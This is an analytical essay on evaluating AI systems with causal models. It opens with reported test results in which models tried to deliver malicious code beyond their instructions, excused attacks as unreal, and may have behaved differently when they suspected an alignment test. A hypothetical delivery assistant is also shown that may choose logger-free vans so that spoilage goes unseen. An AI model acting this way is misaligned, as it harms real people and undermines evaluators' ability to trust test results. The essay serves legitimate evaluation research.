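Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which an evaluation partner mistakenly connected Claude models to the open internet after the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A model would have been right to believe it was being tested, but wrong to infer that its actions had no real effects.

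| Situation | Is it a test? | Can actions affect real people? | Is the test about conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's test in July | yes | yes | no, about hacking skills |
| The four earlier incidents | yes | yes, by mistake | no, about hacking skills |
| The institute's later simulations | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary use | no | yes | no |

Järviniemi and colleagues measured some of these beliefs separately because they could distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more readily than it would in the real world, so a test could overestimate the danger. The test could underestimate the danger if the model holds back because it thinks evaluators are checking its conduct. Telling a model "this is a test" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, like raising a patient's total cholesterol, because it could strengthen either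 belief.

The two beliefs were also more common in some models than in others. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It is hard to know how often it would have done so on the real internet, but the attacks still went beyond what its instructions allowed. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

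When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers identified alignment as at least part of the purpose. The model may have suspected this during the test without writing it down, or the question may have prompted it to work out the answer. An evaluator can't tell from this figure alone whether the belief affected the model's conduct.

This uncertainty matters most for newer models. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in none. But these models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues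 say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment.

Models can also suspect they are in a simulation when they aren't. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of such suspicion in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. A model that excuses an attack because "none of this is real" could therefore make the same excuse during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation.

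## How can an evaluator choose variables and test the choice?

Suppose a wholesaler of chilled food uses an AI assistant to plan deliveries. For each plan, the assistant estimates a "failure risk" as a percentage. An evaluator wants to know what the assistant believes a delay does to the food. They could describe a delay as late or not late, as total hours, or as hours in the depot and hours in the van, counted separately. The criteria for good causal variables don't all lead to the same choice.

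### When the criteria conflict

Proportionality often favours a coarse variable. If a contract fines the wholesaler for any delivery more than two hours late, the total delay is enough to predict the fine. But suppose each extra hour in the cold depot adds 1 point to the assistant's failure risk, and each extra hour in a van adds 4. A three-hour delay could then add anything from 3 to 12 points, depending on how the hours are split between depot and van. This makes delaying a delivery an ambiguous intervention, which is a reason to use separate variables for depot hours and van hours.

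These criteria rarely conflict when there is only one effect to predict, because proportionality also favors more detail when the detail matters. They conflict when the same variables must predict several effects, such as fines and failure risk. An evaluator can't keep the total delay, the depot hours and the van hours in one ordinary causal model without violating independent manipulability, because nobody can change the total while holding both parts fixed. Dropping the total loses no information, but finer variables need more tests, since even ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations of values.

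### What is the assessment for?

Woodward would settle such conflicts by the goal of the inquiry. Danks (2015) argues in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology* that two theories of the same subject can each be best for a different scientific goal, yet differ on what things exist. He supports this with evidence from simulated causal systems and from research on how to divide the oceans into regions.

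Danks distinguishes between predicting something from observations and predicting it from interventions. For example, angry phone calls from customers are a good sign that food has spoiled, but disconnecting the phones won't prevent spoilage. Someone who only wants to forecast spoilage should therefore include the calls, while someone who wants to prevent it should choose variables that affect it. Danks also considers combining all the goals into one weighted score, but knows of no concrete proposal and sees no clear grounds for any particular weights.

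A reasonable goal for an alignment assessment, which neither philosopher discusses, is to predict what a system will do in untested situations and what results it will expect. This goal favours variables that predict the effects of interventions over variables that merely fit past records. It also makes one large error about a dangerous case worse than many small errors about harmless ones.

### A model that no experiment can refute

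Choosing variables to suit a goal doesn't help much if no result could show that the choice was wrong. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald show how easily this could happen to an evaluator in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* They imagine two researchers, Omar and Sofia, discussing two quantities, A and B, which both average zero and tend to rise together. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will still average zero.

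Omar does something that makes B exactly 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says that he must have changed A as well, so he didn't intervene on B alone. He tries something else, and this time A averages zero. Sofia concludes that she was right.

Someone with the opposite view could argue in the same way. Given the correlation in the example, if B causes A, then setting B to 5 should raise the average of A to 2.5.

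| Result after Omar sets B to 5 | Sofia (A causes B) | Her rival (B causes A) |
|---|---|---|
| A is always 1 | "You changed A too" | "You changed A too" |
| A averages 0 | "I was right" | "You changed A too" |
| A averages 2.5 | "You changed A too" | "I was right" |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when it has the results the model predicts, then every causal model that fits the ordinary observations also passes every experiment.

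It is surprisingly hard to avoid this rule, because it follows from four requirements that all sound sensible:

- An action counts as a given intervention if it has exactly the results that the model predicts for that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
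- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates a dependence between variables that the causal graph rules out.

A researcher therefore has to give up at least one of these. They could insist that every action changes only one variable directly, or that it completely overrides that variable's usual causes. Either rule makes it possible to refute a model, but with a long list of actions it may also refute sensible models.

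Another option is to count only the simplest action that makes the intended change. In one of the paper's examples, a person can go to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand positions carry a reward and the third carries a loss. A model that gives a two-in-three chance of a reward for going left is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left-hand positions at random, but wrong if the simplest way is to walk to the nearest one, which carries the loss.

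In established sciences, shared protocols usually settle whether two procedures count as the same intervention, but AI research has fewer such protocols. For example, developers could try to make a language model more honest by training it on people's ratings or on written principles. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

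An evaluator should therefore decide which actions count as which interventions before seeing any results. For the delivery assistant, they might write down that any added waiting time, at the depot or in a van, counts as a longer delay. If they predict that a three-hour delay will add 3 points, and it adds 12 when the food waits in a van, they can't then dismiss the result by saying that time in a van isn't a delay.

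With the rules fixed, an evaluator can sometimes discover that a variable is ambiguous without knowing its components. In a simplified cholesterol example from the same paper, each unit of LDL adds 2 points to a heart disease score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. Both vary equally and independently, so a researcher who has measured only total cholesterol and the score would estimate from the records that each unit of the total adds half a point. If a drug then raises only LDL by one unit, the score rises by 2 points instead of the predicted half point, and the researcher can see the error from those two measurements.

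### How badly does a simple model misstate the effects?

Almost every simple model is a little wrong, so an evaluator also needs to know how wrong it is. In an exact causal abstraction, intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the matching intervention on the simple model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines the error for an intervention as the distance between those two results.

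We can combine the errors from different interventions by taking the largest error, the average, or the probability that the error exceeds some limit. To calculate an average, we need to know how likely each way of carrying out the simple intervention is. For example, one could bring a room to an average of 70°F by overheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will hardly ever do that.

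Consider two simple models of the delivery assistant. In one, each hour of delay adds 1 point to the failure risk, and in the other it adds 2.5 points. Suppose 90% of three-hour delays happen entirely in the depot and 10% entirely in a van.

| Simple model | Largest error | Average error | Chance of an error of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per hour | 9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 2.5 points per hour | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0% |

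The model with 1 point per hour is much better on average, but it misses three-quarters of the risk whenever food waits in a van. For an alignment assessment, the largest error is usually a safer guide than the average. The largest error still depends on which interventions are permitted. If these included only delays in the depot, the same model would appear perfect.

Beckers and colleagues also let the user choose how to measure distance, because people care about different things. If an evaluator cared only about fines, a model whose only cause is total delay might have no error.

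An evaluator can keep an ambiguous variable without splitting it by treating each of its values as a random choice among more detailed ones. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) develop this approach in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* and test it on images. Their running example has two cheap insurance plans, one with 90% of claims approved and the other with 10%. At one company, 80% of the cheap plans sold are the plan with the 90% approval rate, so a claim under a cheap plan from that company has a 74% chance of approval. At another company the proportions are reversed, and the chance is 26%. "Cheap plan" can therefore be a usable variable if the evaluator knows which company sold the plan.

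### Which variables are missing?

An evaluator's list may also lack a common cause of two variables on it. Suppose the wholesaler's newest vans have better refrigeration but no temperature logger, a device that records how warm the load gets. In the delivery records, vans without loggers will then have less spoiled food, even though removing a logger doesn't prevent spoilage.

*Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane, 2026) presents a method for filling such gaps. The researcher provides a detailed causal graph and a few coarse variables, such as a cause and an outcome. The method finds detailed variables that influence two or more coarse ones without going through another coarse variable, and turns them into new coarse variables until no hidden common cause remains. It returns every solution from which nothing can be dropped.

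The method may have several solutions because it can group the detailed variables in different ways. Data can narrow the choice, since two detailed variables can share a coarse variable only if their effects are in the same proportions. Suppose heavy rain adds 2 hours to a van's journey and directly adds 6 points to the failure risk, on top of any risk from the longer journey. If roadworks add 1 hour and 3 points, the proportions match and we can combine the two as "road conditions", but if they add 1 hour and 10 points, we have to keep them separate.

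Massidda and colleagues tested the method on simulated data after hiding every coarse variable except the cause and the outcome. It recovered the missing variables when the data met its conditions. The method assumes that all effects are linear and that the detailed graph is known and complete, and for some graphs no solution exists. Researchers know every connection in a neural network, but neural networks aren't linear, so researchers can't yet apply the method to them directly.

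### Testing the delivery assistant

An evaluator could combine these ideas in a six-step procedure, though no published study appears to have carried out all six steps on one AI system.

1. Write down the variables, their possible values and the actions that count as interventions on each.
2. Choose at least one rival set of variables.
3. Change each variable in several different ways. If the results differ, split the variable or state the conditions that make the difference.
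4. Let the system propose variables.
5. Compare the predictions from each set on new cases.
6. Report what holds in every set, and name the variables behind any other finding.

For the delivery assistant, the evaluator starts with total delay because the planning software already records it. Rice would accept this as a reason for the choice. The evaluator counts adding waiting time at the depot or in any van as an intervention, provided the food, the weather and the customer stay the same. The rival set has two variables, depot hours and van hours.

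Adding three hours in the depot raises the failure risk by 3 points, while adding three hours in a van raises it by 12. Because the parts of total delay have different effects, the evaluator splits it into separate variables.

The evaluator then asks the assistant what else it would want to know before estimating the risk, without giving it a list of options. The assistant mentions the type of food, the outside temperature and, surprisingly, whether the van has a temperature logger. All the tests so far have used vans with loggers, so the evaluator repeats the three-hour delay in a van without one, and the failure risk doesn't rise.

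The assistant may be assuming that vans without loggers have better refrigeration. To check, the evaluator describes two vans that are identical except for the logger, and gets the same result. The effect of van hours therefore depends on the circumstances, like the effect of biodiversity in Dong's example. The evaluator doesn't need to split van hours any further, but does have to specify whether the van has a logger.

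That makes three sets of variables to compare on new deliveries. For total delay, the evaluator uses 2.5 points per hour.

| New case | Total delay | Depot and van hours | Depot hours, van hours and logger | Assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours in the depot | +10 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 hours in the depot, 2 in a van with a logger | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 4 hours in a van without a logger | +10 | +16 | 0 | 0 |

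More detail doesn't always help. In the last case, separating depot hours from van hours gives a worse prediction than using total delay, because the separated set leaves out the condition that matters. In the second case all three sets are correct, so an evaluator who tried only that case couldn't tell which set to use.

The evaluator decided in advance that any van in the fleet would count. This answers an objection that someone who preferred the variable set without the logger might raise, that the last case is unfair because a van with no logger is a different kind of vehicle.

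All three sets of variables support the conclusion that the assistant expects longer delays to raise the failure risk in vans with loggers. Only the set that includes the logger predicts that the same delay makes no difference in vans without one, so the evaluator should mention the logger when reporting this result.

The finding also suggests that the evaluator misunderstood what the assistant means by "failure". The assistant may be predicting whether the customer will reject the delivery, rather than whether the food will spoil. Rejection is less likely if nobody can prove that the food got warm. The evaluator could test this by asking about a charity that has agreed to accept every delivery. If the assistant still puts the failure risk at zero however long the food waits in a van with a logger, it is probably predicting rejection. The evaluator should also offer it two otherwise identical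 vans, one with a logger and one without, for a delivery that is bound to be late. If it regularly picks the van without a logger, its decisions depend on this variable too, and customers may receive spoiled food without knowing it.

### Which steps have researchers tried on AI systems?

Researchers have tried several of these steps separately, mostly on variables inside neural networks.

| Step | Closest test on an AI system |
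|---|---|
| Fix the interventions in advance | Routine when researchers swap activations between runs, but a proposal for questions and decisions |
| Try rival sets | Several studies compare rival hypotheses about a network's variables, but apparently none rewords a causal question in different variables while keeping the situation the same |
| Split variables | Li and colleagues sorted inputs into groups to find variables missing from hypotheses about language models |
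| Let the system propose variables | Saulus and colleagues extracted variables from small networks that test divisibility by 6 |
| Compare predictions on new cases | Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on unfamiliar names |
| Report what holds across sets | A proposal |

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* cites about ten works that use causal abstraction to interpret AI models, but notes that researchers don't agree on which version suits which situation. To compare rival sets of variables inside a network, an evaluator also needs to limit how flexible the map between neurons and variables can be, because otherwise almost any hypothesis passes.

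Most of these experiments examined how a network computes its answer, so they don't show that the same steps would reveal what a system believes about causes in the world. The delivery assistant would be easier to test in one respect, because an evaluator can edit its plans and read its estimates without looking inside it.
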